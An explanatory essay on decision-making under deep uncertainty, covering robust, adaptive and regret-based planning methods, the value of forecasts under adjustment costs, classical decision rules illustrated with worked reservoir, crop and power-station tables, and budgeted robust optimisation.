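# Planning for many possible futures instead of one forecast: robust, adaptive and option-preserving methods and what they cost

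## What planning without a trusted forecast means

Planning under deep uncertainty is the branch of decision analysis for choices where nobody has a forecast worth trusting. Its practitioners look for plans that will do tolerably well across many possible futures, where a *future* is one complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out. They accept that such a plan will seldom be the best one for the future that occurs. Much of the work concerns water supply, flood defence, energy and climate policy. Researchers in economics, entrepreneurship and machine learning have also worked on versions of the same problem, often without reference to one another.

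A planner who prepares for several futures usually does worse than a rival who prepared for the right one. Two questions run through the subject. The first is how much worse that planner does. The second is whether planners far more capable than any today would outdo people mainly by preparing for several futures or by forecasting well enough not to need to. The second question applies in particular to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

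### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The field's oldest distinction, between risk and uncertainty, comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) traced business profits to the limits of foresight. He observed that some hazards cause a business no real difficulty because their combined losses are predictable. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant proportion of them do, so the loss becomes a fixed cost that customers pay for in the price. Fire insurance works on the same principle, because a company that covers thousands of buildings can convert each owner's hazard into a steady premium. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured in this way and kept "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

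Two men are about to draw from an urn of red and black balls. One knows that it holds three red balls for every black one, so for him the draw is a matter of risk. The other knows only that both colours are present, so he has no proportion to work with. Knight conceded that if this second man had to bet, he would have to act as though the colours were equally likely. Anyone who must act can produce odds if pressed, and a long tradition in decision theory holds that he should do so and calculate from them.

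Someone drawing from an urn without knowing the mix of colours still knows what can come out, how the drawing works and which colour they want. Under deep uncertainty, some of that knowledge is missing too. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that describes the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and climate policy, which the book uses as an illustration, has all three. Scientists might eventually agree on a probability distribution for a physical quantity such as the sensitivity of the climate to greenhouse gases. But no comparable evidence will settle how likely new technology is to make cutting emissions cheap, and governments with different interests will keep valuing the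 results differently.

Uncertainty is a matter of degree. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau et al., 2019) opens with a scale of four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. Mail delivery is at level 1, where the past is a good enough guide. Choosing a supermarket queue is at level 2, where ordinary probability applies. At level 3 the planner can list a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, as when someone leaves an umbrella in the car in case of rain. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, which includes cases where the planner can still bound the possibilities with a large set of futures and cases where the planner knows only that he does not know. Most methods address the bounded cases, and it is hard to see how a computer could test a plan against an event that nobody has described.

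Lempert and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that putting probabilities on such futures helps. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so even a careful survey of expert opinion will contain the same error. And where the parties already disagree about what to do, each has a motive to choose probabilities that favour its own position. Marchau and Walker report a serious reply from the climate debate, which is that if experts decline to supply probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. I think neither side can win this argument outright, because both describe things that happen. Planners can partly get around the disagreement by asking how far the probabilities would have to move before the recommended plan changed. If they would have to move a very long way, the exact figures matter much less in practice.

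### Predicting first or testing the plan first

Lempert and colleagues call the standard method *predict-then-act*. Analysts predict the outcome of each option and assign it a value. Where they are unsure, they weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the average. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest average. Critics of the method accept that it has served well in finance and engineering, and that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a choice when its assumptions hold, but they object that its advice is unreliable when those assumptions fail.

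The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows how that can go wrong. Marchau and Walker recount that most of the traffic studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price response of the ferry operators. The studies greatly overestimated the tunnel's revenue, and twenty years after it opened in 1994 it still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. Adding probabilities alone would not have fixed the forecasts, because a range of traffic figures computed from a model without budget airlines also leaves out their effect.

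The alternative starts with a proposed plan, and analysts treat the claim that it works as a hypothesis to refute. They use a computer to search a large set of plausible futures for those in which the plan fails. If they find any, the planners can repair the plan or accept the weakness. If a thorough search finds none, the case for the plan is stronger. For the tunnel, the analysts would have asked how low traffic could fall before the project could no longer pay its debts, and what could make it fall that far. They could have listed cheap flights as a possible cause without judging them likely.

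The method makes planners less dependent on a forecast, but they still have to imagine the futures they plan for. Lempert and colleagues admit that no finite model can contain everything that might matter, and they advise analysts to err on the side of including futures that look implausible. The method's firmer advantage may be political, since people who expect different futures can sometimes agree on a plan that works in all of them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), a chapter on RAND's version of the method, describes the aim as using computation "not to make better predictions" but to reach better decisions.

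### The dispute over combat models

RAND, a non-profit research institution in California, came to this approach partly through a debate about war simulations. By 1980 the US government relied heavily on quantitative models for defence budgeting. *Models, Data, and War*, a report to Congress from the federal audit office (GAO), criticised the foundation of those analyses and stressed the need for human judgment in them. Meanwhile, model builders were trying to make their simulations more realistic. *Concepts for improving the military content of automated war games* (Davis, 1982) described RAND's attempt to express as rules the high-level decisions that the United States and the Soviet Union would face in a conflict.

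After the Falklands War of April to June 1982, in which Britain retook the islands from Argentina, analysts at the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency simulated the campaign in a wargame. Their report, *The Falklands Wargame*, records results "reasonably comparable with history". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the analysts already knew the outcome, credited good gaming largely to the human players, and acknowledged that they could not represent the intangibles of combat. A replay can show that a model can produce what happened, but to predict the war, the modellers would have had to pick that outcome from the others in advance.

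In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Defense Department's approach to modelling "fatally flawed". They drew on a workshop of senior analysts from RAND and two other laboratories, all of whom had built or used military models. They argued that officials were spending money on connecting simulations to one another and far too little on finding out whether the simulations' contents were true. They wanted the department to use combat models less to produce answers and more to organise knowledge and explore.

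*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) explained why the trouble kept recurring. Bankes imagines a combat model, built by the best experts with the best data, that grows to several million lines of code. Its users can run only a few cases, hardly anyone can explain a given result, and eventually the users abandon the model and start work on its successor. Bankes points out that enormous programs that simulate wind tunnels and nuclear explosions have been great successes despite their size, because engineers can check them by experiment. Nobody can stage a world war several times to see which combat model is right. When modellers cannot test for accuracy, they tend to add detail instead, which gives only an illusion of realism.

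Bankes built on this diagnosis in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), which drew a distinction that the field still uses. A *consolidative* model combines the known facts into a substitute for the real system, and its output is treated as a prediction. An *exploratory* model works out what would follow if a particular set of guesses were correct. A single run is therefore almost useless as a forecast, but many runs over different sets of guesses can show which conclusions hold under all of them, or reveal a single case in which a favoured plan fails. In his earlier paper, Bankes had compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but is not in itself a reason to believe it.

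Researchers soon applied the idea to other problems. Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s they were working separately at RAND on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, while Bankes was asking what imperfect models could contribute to decisions about the next war. In each case, the past was a poor guide to the system they were studying.

### Kinds of plan and measures of cost

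To define the terms, suppose a town must choose the size of a reservoir without knowing whether the coming decades will be wet or dry. The figures are invented and give the net benefit of each choice, in millions.

| Reservoir | Wet future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 88 | 60 |
| Large | 60 | 80 |

Suppose the official forecast is for wet decades. The small reservoir is the *forecast-optimal plan* because it performs best if the forecast is right. The medium reservoir is a *robust plan* because it is acceptable in both futures, though best in neither. An *adaptive plan* states in advance what the town will monitor and how it will respond. For example, the town might build the small reservoir on foundations that can carry a higher dam, measure the inflow each year, and raise the dam if the average drops below a stated figure. Planners call the inflow a *signpost*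 and the stated figure a *trigger*. Adaptive plans are often robust as well, though a badly chosen trigger can make one fragile.

If the forecast proves right, the town loses some performance by having chosen the robust plan. This loss is the *price of robustness*, which here is 100 minus 88, or 12 million.

*Regret* is the shortfall of a choice from the best choice available to someone who knew the future. Every plan has a regret in every future. The medium reservoir's is 12 in the wet future and 20 in the dry one; the small reservoir's is zero if the decades are wet and 60 if they are dry. (Researchers in online learning, where a program makes a long series of choices, use the word for a different comparison.)

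The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the future before choosing, and calculating it requires probabilities. If the wet future has a 90 per cent chance, the small reservoir is the best bet, with an average benefit of 92 million. A town that knew the future before choosing would average 98 million, so the knowledge is worth 6 million. At even odds, the best bet is the medium reservoir, with an average benefit of 74 million. A fully informed town would average 90 million, so the same knowledge is worth 16 million.

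The same table gives costs of 12, 20, 6 and 16 million, all of them correct. The price of robustness is easy to confuse with the medium reservoir's regret because the two are equal in the wet future, but the price leaves out the dry future, where the medium reservoir beats the small one by 40 million. Regret covers both futures, but it compares the plan with what the town would have chosen had it known which future was coming. The value of perfect information measures what the town loses on average by making its best bet without that knowledge, so it changes with the odds and does not evaluate the medium reservoir. Percentages can also mislead, because the 12 million is 12 per cent of the best result in the wet future, while the 20 million is 25 per cent of the best result in the dry one. Two studies could therefore describe the same plan, one reporting a low price of robustness and the other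 high regret.

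## Deciding how much a forecast is worth

The town choosing a reservoir would gain 6 or 16 million, depending on the odds, from knowing the future before it built. Those figures assume that it can't change its choice later. Most planners keep receiving forecasts after they have started, and many can revise their plans in response. For them, a better long-range forecast is worth only what it adds to the forecasts they will receive later anyway, which may be very little.

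The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, built a model to find out how much a forecast is worth. An earlier draft, Millner and Heyen (2018), repeats a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in his unit found that the month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered the reply, the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but "needs them for planning purposes".

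Five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an American Economic Association article about the model. Whether forecasting further ahead would help depends on what the user can change after the forecast arrives.

### A farmer with one chance to choose

The AEA article gives the example of farmers, who cannot change their crop if the weather two months later is worse than they hoped. Suppose a farmer must choose between maize and sorghum, which would earn these invented profits.

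| Crop | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 | 20 |
| Sorghum | 70 | 60 |

If the two seasons are equally likely, sorghum is the better choice, with an average of 65. A farmer with a perfect forecast at sowing time would plant maize before wet seasons and sorghum before dry ones, for an average of 80. The forecast is worth 15, the difference between the two averages, but it is worth nothing if it arrives a month after sowing.

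Now suppose the farmer can resow the field after a month, at a cost of 5, and that a perfect forecast always arrives by then. She can sow maize and switch to sorghum if the forecast is dry, which gives her 100 in wet seasons and 55 in dry ones, or 77.5 on average. A perfect long-range forecast at sowing time would raise this average only to 80, so it is worth 2.5. If resowing costs 20, her average without the long-range forecast falls to 70, and that forecast is worth 10. If resowing costs 30 or more, she gains nothing by planning to switch, and the long-range forecast is worth the full 15.

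The weather and the quality of the early forecast are the same in every case. Only the cost of changing the plan differs, and that cost determines how well a late forecast can replace an early one.

### A planner who can keep adjusting

Millner and Heyen's planner makes a choice in every period, without end. In each period some setting, θ, would suit conditions best. For a firm, θ might be the most profitable level of output at current prices. The planner inherits a setting X from the previous period, chooses a new one, X′, and suffers a loss of

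½(X′ − θ)² + ½α(X′ − X)².

The first term is the penalty for missing the target. The second is the cost of adjustment, and α sets its size. Squaring makes abrupt changes expensive. With α = 3, a move of 10 units costs 150, while two moves of 5 units cost 75 in total. The firm can meet a small rise in demand with overtime, but for a large one it has to hire staff and buy machinery. Early warning is useful because it lets the planner move gradually. The planner also discounts the future, so a loss in the next period counts for a fraction β of the same loss today.

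At the end of each period, the planner receives a new forecast for every future period. Each forecast's accuracy depends only on how far away that period is. A forecast for a date ten periods away is therefore the first of ten for that date, and the planner combines them all, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

The rule that minimises expected losses is

X′ = aX + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

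where μ₀ is the planner's best estimate of the current target, μ₁ is the estimate for the next period, and so on. The coefficients are

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ)

bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ.

The weights add up to 1, so the new setting is a weighted average of the old setting and all the expected targets. If adjustment is free (α → 0), a falls to 0 and b₀ rises to 1, so the planner aims at the current target and ignores later ones. As α grows without limit, a approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, so the planner keeps the old setting regardless of the forecasts. Long-range forecasts can therefore be useful only between these extremes.

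An α of 3 is already a high adjustment cost. Millner and Heyen calculate that a planner facing this cost would follow less than 10 per cent of the variation in a randomly fluctuating target, even knowing the whole sequence in advance. With α = 3 and β = 0.95, the formula gives a ≈ 0.58, so the inherited setting gets more than half the weight. The current target gets 0.19, and the weight on each further period falls by a factor of aβ, about 0.55. The current period and the next four together receive 95 per cent of the weight the planner gives to expected targets.

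If the planner expects the target to rise permanently by 100 units this period, the rule moves the setting by 42 units now. If the rise is due in three periods, the setting moves by 7 units now, and if it is due in ten, by a tenth of a unit.

Errors in distant forecasts matter even less than these weights suggest. Because losses grow with the square of the error, the expected loss from uncertainty depends on the square of the weight, and that square is multiplied by about 0.30 with each period further ahead. The same variance therefore adds about 30 per cent as much loss when it is in the next period's target as when it is in the current one, and about 9 per cent as much when it is in the target after that.

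### How far ahead it pays to see

The same rule shows how much foresight would reduce the loss in a simple case. Suppose the target has been steady for a long time and then jumps once, permanently. The table gives the total discounted loss, with α = 3 and β = 0.95, for planners whose forecasts are perfect up to a certain horizon and contain no information beyond it.

| Range of perfect forecasts | Total loss |
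|---|---|
| No forecasts | 100 |
| 1 period | 58 |
| 2 periods | 44 |
| 3 periods | 40 |
| 4 periods | 39 |
| Unlimited | 38 |

The planner with no forecasts finds out about the jump only after missing the target. Even unlimited foresight leaves a loss of 38, because moving still incurs an adjustment cost. Forecasts three periods ahead achieve 97 per cent of the saving from unlimited foresight. If α is 30 instead of 3, they achieve only 67 per cent, and reaching 98 per cent takes forecasts about ten periods ahead. A higher adjustment cost lengthens the useful range of a forecast, but the range is still not very long even after a tenfold increase.

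Real forecasts are imperfect at every range, which makes the comparison harder. Millner and Heyen start by asking what a very small improvement in accuracy would be worth if the planner had no other useful forecasts. Relative to the same improvement one period ahead, an improvement m periods ahead is worth

Rₘ = β^(m−1) × (1/φ)^(m−1) × [1 − (a²β)^m] / (1 − a²β).

The first factor applies discounting, which reduces the value of long-range accuracy. The second factor raises it, because the planner knows less about distant periods and so has more to learn; a smaller φ means this prior knowledge fades faster with distance. The last factor is the benefit of early warning. With α = 3 and β = 0.95, it never exceeds 1.46, however long the warning. But if φ is smaller than β, the second factor outweighs the first and Rₘ grows without limit. With φ = 0.9, a small improvement ten periods ahead is worth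 about 2.4 times as much as the same improvement one period ahead.

This calculation leaves out later forecasts for the same date, so it can overstate the case for paying for long-range forecasts when a planner is very uncertain about the distant future. A forecast's precision is 1 divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent forecasts add up. Suppose the planner's prior estimate has a precision of 1. A long-range forecast that also has a precision of 1 halves the variance, from 1 to 0.5. But if a short-range forecast with a precision of 9 will arrive before the date anyway, the final variance will be 0.10 without the long-range forecast and 0.09 with it. The long-range forecast still helps the planner start moving early, but most of its information will soon be out of date.

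To account for this overlap, Millner and Heyen gave the planner an imaginary budget of precision to divide among forecasts of different ranges. With β = 0.95 and a budget equal to the precision of the planner's prior estimate of the current target, most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when φ was smaller than β. Higher adjustment costs moved some of the budget to longer ranges, but even very high costs left very little for forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

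These figures come from the draft. In the abstract of the published article, Millner and Heyen conclude more cautiously that short-run predictability "can be much more important", even when adjustment costs are high and the long run is very uncertain. The result depends on having reasonably good forecasts. When the budget in the draft was fifty times smaller than the prior precision, more of it went to long-range forecasts, because no short-range forecasts were accurate enough to make them redundant. Millner and Heyen consider that case unrealistic, but it may be less so for new technologies and political upheavals, which nobody forecasts well at any range.

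The budget also treats accuracy as equally expensive at every range. In practice, as Millner and Heyen point out, better measurements of present conditions can often improve a short-range forecast, while a better long-range forecast may need new science. This strengthens their case. But a period in the model is the interval between forecast updates, which may be a day for the weather and a quarter for inflation. If a city received new climate projections every five years, few people would call a forecast four periods ahead short-range, because it would be for twenty years from now.

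### Where the result stops holding

Squared losses make the model solvable, but they also remove any reason for a robust plan. The rule uses only the planner's best estimates, so a planner who is nearly certain of the target and one who is guessing will make the same choice if their estimates agree. This would be bad advice for a flood wall, because a wall a metre too low can cost a city far more than one a metre too high. The builders should add height when they are unsure. Information about the most dangerous futures would also be worth more than the model implies, at any range. The planner in the model also knows how accurate every forecast is, so she faces risk in Knight's sense. Planners under deep uncertainty can use the result only where they have short-range forecasts they trust.

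In the model, the target in each period is independent of the others, so a forecast for one date gives no information about any other. Millner and Heyen needed this assumption to measure the value of each forecast range separately. It is unrealistic for something like sea level, where a forecast for 2060 also helps to predict the level in 2050. But the result does not seem to depend on the assumption, because the permanent jump in the table violates it and short-range forecasts still provide most of the saving.

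The value of a long-range forecast also depends on whether it covers the whole path or only the end. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) examines this for operators of thermal power plants that back up offshore wind. A perfect forecast of every hour up to a given time cannot lose value as it gets longer, because the longer forecast contains the shorter one. But a perfect forecast of the sixth hour alone can be worth less than one of the next hour, because the operator still doesn't know how much power to have ready in between. A projection for a single distant year has the same weakness if the planner must act before then.

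Frequent updates can also do harm. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) notes that unstable forecasts can impose costs on users and erode their trust, and it cites a forecaster who smoothed his figures because his customers could not stand the jumps. In Millner and Heyen's model, the planner pays to change her setting but not to process a new forecast.

A more serious limit is the assumption that the planner cannot influence the target. Millner and Heyen consider this reasonable for a small country adapting to climate change, but not for the whole world deciding how much to emit, since its emissions affect the climate it will face. The same objection applies to a very large firm, and presumably to a superintelligence. Such an actor needs to know what its own actions will cause, sometimes long afterwards, and a forecast of outside conditions does not provide that.

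The value of a long-range forecast also depends on how the cost of adjusting varies with the size of the move. Millner and Heyen argue that squared costs favour long-range forecasts because they make gradual movement cheaper than one large move. If costs were proportional to the size of the move, the planner would save nothing by spreading it out. But many changes, such as resowing a field, have a large fixed cost, which the model does not cover. A planner facing such a cost will move rarely and must choose a setting that will serve until the next move. Forecasts covering that whole interval could then be valuable, so squared costs may not favour long-range forecasting as much as Millner and Heyen suggest.

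The extreme case is a choice that the planner can make freely once and never revise. The best setting is then the average of all the expected targets, weighted only by discounting. With β = 0.95, the current period and the next four receive 23 per cent of the weight, compared with 95 per cent for the planner who could adjust at α = 3. Periods ten or more steps away receive 60 per cent. Later forecasts are worthless, because the planner cannot act on them, and a long-range forecast keeps its full value, as it did for the farmer who could not resow. (Economists who study irreversible investment also ask whether such a planner should wait before choosing.)

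Many projects combine both kinds of decision. The town could raise its dam later if the climate turned dry, but only if it had built foundations strong enough to carry the extra height. A forecast of rainfall in fifty years' time could therefore matter a lot when the town decides how strong to make the foundations, though it matters little to how high the dam should be today.

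## Choosing a measure of robustness and pricing it

Millner and Heyen's planner can work from one best estimate of each target. A city building a flood wall can't, and neither can a planner without a usable estimate. They have to compare how each plan would turn out in several futures, and usually no plan does best in all of them. Around 1950, economists and statisticians proposed most of the best-known rules for such comparisons. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand, and different rules often lead to different plans.

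### Five rules applied to one table

Suppose an electricity company must serve every customer in its region but does not know how much power they will use in twenty years. Plan A is to build a power station sized for medium demand. If demand is higher, the company must buy the shortfall at a high price. Plan B is to buy power from other producers under long-term contracts, and plan C is to build a very large power station. The figures are invented and show net benefit in millions.

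| Plan | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 130 |

If the official forecast is for middle demand, A is the forecast-optimal plan. A company that does not trust the forecast can score each plan instead. In the formulas below, v(x, s) is the payoff of plan x in future s, v*(s) is the best payoff of any listed plan in that future, and n is the number of futures.

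| Rule | Score of plan x | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | minₛ v(x, s) | highest |
| Savage | maxₛ [v*(s) − v(x, s)] | lowest |
| Hurwicz | h × maxₛ v(x, s) + (1 − h) × minₛ v(x, s) | highest |
| Laplace | (1/n) × Σₛ v(x, s) | highest |
| Domain criterion | share of futures in which v(x, s) ≥ t | highest |

Wald's rule picks the plan with the highest worst-case payoff. The worst payoffs of A, B and C are 20, 50 and 0, so it picks B. Savage's rule picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best payoff available in each future. Across the three futures, A's regrets are 30, 0 and 90, B's are 0, 40 and 70, and C's are 50, 30 and 0. The largest regrets are 90, 70 and 50, so Savage's rule picks C.

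The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought a decision-maker might reasonably give some weight to the best case as well. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that he set out his rule in 1951 in a short note for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The rule gives the best case a weight h, which runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. In this table, anyone with h below about 0.42 picks B and anyone with a higher h picks C.

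Laplace's rule treats the futures as equally likely and averages each plan's payoffs, which gives 53 for A, 57 for B and 67 for C. The domain criterion counts the futures in which a plan reaches some acceptable payoff t, and a computer can apply it to thousands of futures as easily as to three. Plan B ranks first when t is 50 because it reaches that payoff in all three futures, but when t is 65 it falls short in all of them and C ranks first with two.

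None of the rules selects A, but it may still be the right choice if the forecast is good enough. Let p be the probability of middle demand, and suppose the remaining probability is split equally between low and high demand. A then has an expected benefit of 100p + 30(1 − p), and C has 70p + 65(1 − p). A is ahead only if p is above 35/65, or about 0.54. If a company gives middle demand a 45 per cent chance, that is the most likely future, but the company should not build for it because C has the higher expected benefit.

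### Adding an adaptive plan

Plan D is a smaller power station on a site with room for a second unit. The company monitors demand and builds the second unit only if demand passes a stated figure.

| Plan | Low | Middle | High | Largest regret | Average | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 53 | – |
| B | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 57 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 130 | 50 | 67 | 30 |
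| D | 45 | 85 | 110 | 20 | 80 | 15 |

D is close to the best plan in all three futures, though it is never the best. Its largest regret is 20, against 50 for C, so Savage's rule now picks D. Laplace's rule does too, as does Hurwicz's for any h between about 0.09 and 0.69. Wald's rule still picks B, because D would earn 5 million less than B in the worst case.

The price of robustness relative to A is 40 million for B, 30 million for C and 15 million for D. When D is available, the forecast has to be much more reliable before the company should follow it, because A beats D in expectation only if the probability of middle demand is above 0.76.

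Knowing the future is also worth less when D is available. If the futures are equally likely, a company that knew which one was coming would average 93 million. A company that didn't know would average at best 67 million without D, so the knowledge would be worth 27 million. With D, it would be worth 13 million. Likewise, the farmer who could resow her field cheaply had reason to pay less for a long-range forecast.

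These figures depend on the company noticing the rise in demand in time and building the second unit on budget. If the unit cost 40 million more than planned, D would earn 70 in high demand and its largest regret would be 60, so C would again be the choice under Savage's rule.

### When the rules disagree

If plan B ranks first under one respectable rule and plan C under another, an analyst can seemingly call either plan robust by choosing the rule afterwards. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) measured how often rules disagree. They used sets of plans from three water-management studies and checked whether two rules put each pair of plans in the same order. These were 72 ways to expand Adelaide's water supply under 125 futures, 19 ways to operate Lake Como in Italy under 28 futures, and 11 flood-protection plans for an imaginary Dutch river, the Waas, under 3,000.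 The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the rules agreed. "Best case" is Hurwicz's rule with h at 1.

| Rules compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Savage | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Wald and Savage | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Wald and Laplace | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Wald and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

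Laplace's and Savage's rules nearly always agreed, even though Laplace's averages over all futures and Savage's uses only each plan's largest regret. Wald's rule agreed well with both except in Adelaide, where many plans did not meet demand in even one year of the worst future. Those plans all scored zero under Wald's rule, so much of the disagreement came from ties between plans that the other rules could rank. The inability to rank them is still a serious defect, because a planner facing a very bad worst case is the most likely to use Wald's rule.

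Two rules can also agree on 95 per cent of pairs and still disagree about which plan is best. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so at that level of agreement the rules would order about 128 pairs differently.

McPhail and colleagues reply that the rules suit different decisions. A city must not run out of water, so it should use the domain criterion, which counts the futures in which a plan meets demand. If planners are worried about spending too much on desalination plants that turn out to be unnecessary, regret is a better measure. The more damage a failure would do, the more weight planners should give to bad futures.

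This works best when the planner can define failure. Suppose the electricity company needs 45 million to pay its debts. B and D both earn at least that in every future, and D earns far more than B in two of them. If the company needs 50 million, only B is safe. Wald's rule recommends B in both cases. When the company needs only 45 million, following the rule means giving up 25 million in middle demand and 50 million in high demand for an extra 5 million in low demand that makes no difference to its survival.

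### Plans that change the ranking without being chosen

Another objection is specific to Savage's rule. Suppose the company adds plan E, selling most of its assets now, to the original three plans. E would earn 90 in low demand and 20 in each of the other futures. The best available payoff in low demand rises from 50 to 90, so every other plan's regret there rises by 40.

| Plan | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
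|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 90 |
| E | – | 110 |

E has the largest regret, so nobody who follows Savage's rule would choose it, but its presence moves the choice from C to B. A contractor who hoped to sell the company long-term power could exploit this by asking the analysts to include E. Decision theorists say the rule violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. They have known of this weakness since Savage's original 1951 paper, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that adding or removing a plan never changes the order of the others under rules that rank plans by their worst expected payoff.

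Defenders of the regret rule can answer that E is relevant because with it the company could make 90 million out of a slump. Anyone who cares about missed opportunities should want to know that before choosing C, which would make nothing. New plans can also affect a choice by regret only in limited ways. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a weaker condition that such choices can satisfy, the "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives". Under this condition, adding a plan that is not strictly the best in any future does not change the choice among the old plans, unless the new plan is chosen instead. This applies to D but not to E. Analysts can also measure regret against a fixed benchmark for each future, as some of the studies that McPhail and colleagues reviewed do, and then no new plan can change the order of the old ones.

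In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor, working at RAND, compared the rules by the general conditions, or axioms, that a sensible rule might satisfy. One such condition, listed in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), is that a bonus paid in some future whatever the company does should not affect its choice. Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate it. Suppose the government promises the company 20 million if demand is low, whichever plan it has adopted. The worst payoff of B rises from 50 to 60 and that of D from 45 to 65, so Wald's rule switches from B to D. Regrets don't change, because the bonus raises every payoff in that future equally.

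The plan that Laplace's rule selects depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If she splits low demand into "low because of a recession" and "low because of efficient appliances", with the same payoffs in each, low demand gets half the weight instead of a third. Among the original three plans, B now averages 55 and C only 50, so the rule selects B instead of C, even though the possible futures and their payoffs are the same as before.

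Savage himself showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking axioms must act as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. For people who accept all those axioms, the oddities above are a good reason to estimate probabilities. People who can't agree on probabilities have to choose which oddity to accept, and they can check whether it affects their decision. In this example it mostly doesn't. Adding E raises D's largest regret from 20 to 45, but that is still lower than any other option's, and B would beat D under Savage's rule only if E earned more than 115 million in low demand. D also keeps the highest average when the analyst splits low demand in two.

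### Protecting against a limited number of errors

The company could list its futures because there were only three. A firm loading a ship with 200 items of uncertain weight can't list them all. Even if each item could only be heavy or light, there would be 2²⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 61 digits. For such problems, engineers use *robust optimisation*. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* explains that this method describes uncertainty with a set of possible values instead of probabilities. The solution must satisfy its constraints for every combination of values in this *uncertainty set*. How much performance the solution gives up to be robust depends on the set's size and shape.

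The simplest uncertainty set lets every uncertain number take its worst value at once. Allen Soyster worked out how to plan for this in the early 1970s, but his plans sacrifice a lot of performance for safety. Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and others later used ellipsoids, which exclude cases where many numbers are extreme together. These plans sacrifice less performance, but the calculations become nonlinear and are harder to apply when the choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to load an item.

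Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, which a journal published in 2004, offered a set that keeps the problem linear. Consider a constraint such as a weight limit,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

where xⱼ is the planner's choice, such as whether to load item j, and aⱼ is the item's estimated weight. The true weight may lie anywhere between aⱼ − âⱼ and aⱼ + âⱼ. The planner sets a budget, Γ, for how many of the n weights may reach their worst values at the same time. For a whole number Γ, the protected constraint is

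a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

If Γ is 0, this is the original constraint with no protection. If Γ equals n, it is Soyster's method. In between, the plan satisfies the constraint whenever no more than Γ weights deviate.

The plan will probably satisfy the constraint even if all the weights deviate, because some items will be lighter than expected and offset the heavier ones. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent and symmetric, so that an item is as likely to be 2 kilograms too heavy as 2 kilograms too light. They then prove that the probability of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). They also derive a tighter bound, which for large n is approximately

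1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To keep this bound at 1 per cent, Γ must be about 1 + 2.33√n. The budget therefore grows with the square root of the number of uncertain values, and its share of the total shrinks.

| Uncertain values | Budget Γ for a risk of at most 1% | Share of the values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
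| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

To test the method, Bertsimas and Sim took 200 items with estimated weights between 20 and 29, each uncertain by 10 per cent, and a weight limit of 4,000. With no protection, the most valuable load was worth 5,592. Setting Γ to 36.8 cut the risk of exceeding the limit to at most 0.57 per cent and lowered the value to 5,506, a loss of 1.54 per cent. Full protection lowered it to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 per cent. Removing the remaining risk of at most 0.57 per cent therefore lowered the value by a further 223, more than twice the 86 lost in reducing the risk to that level.

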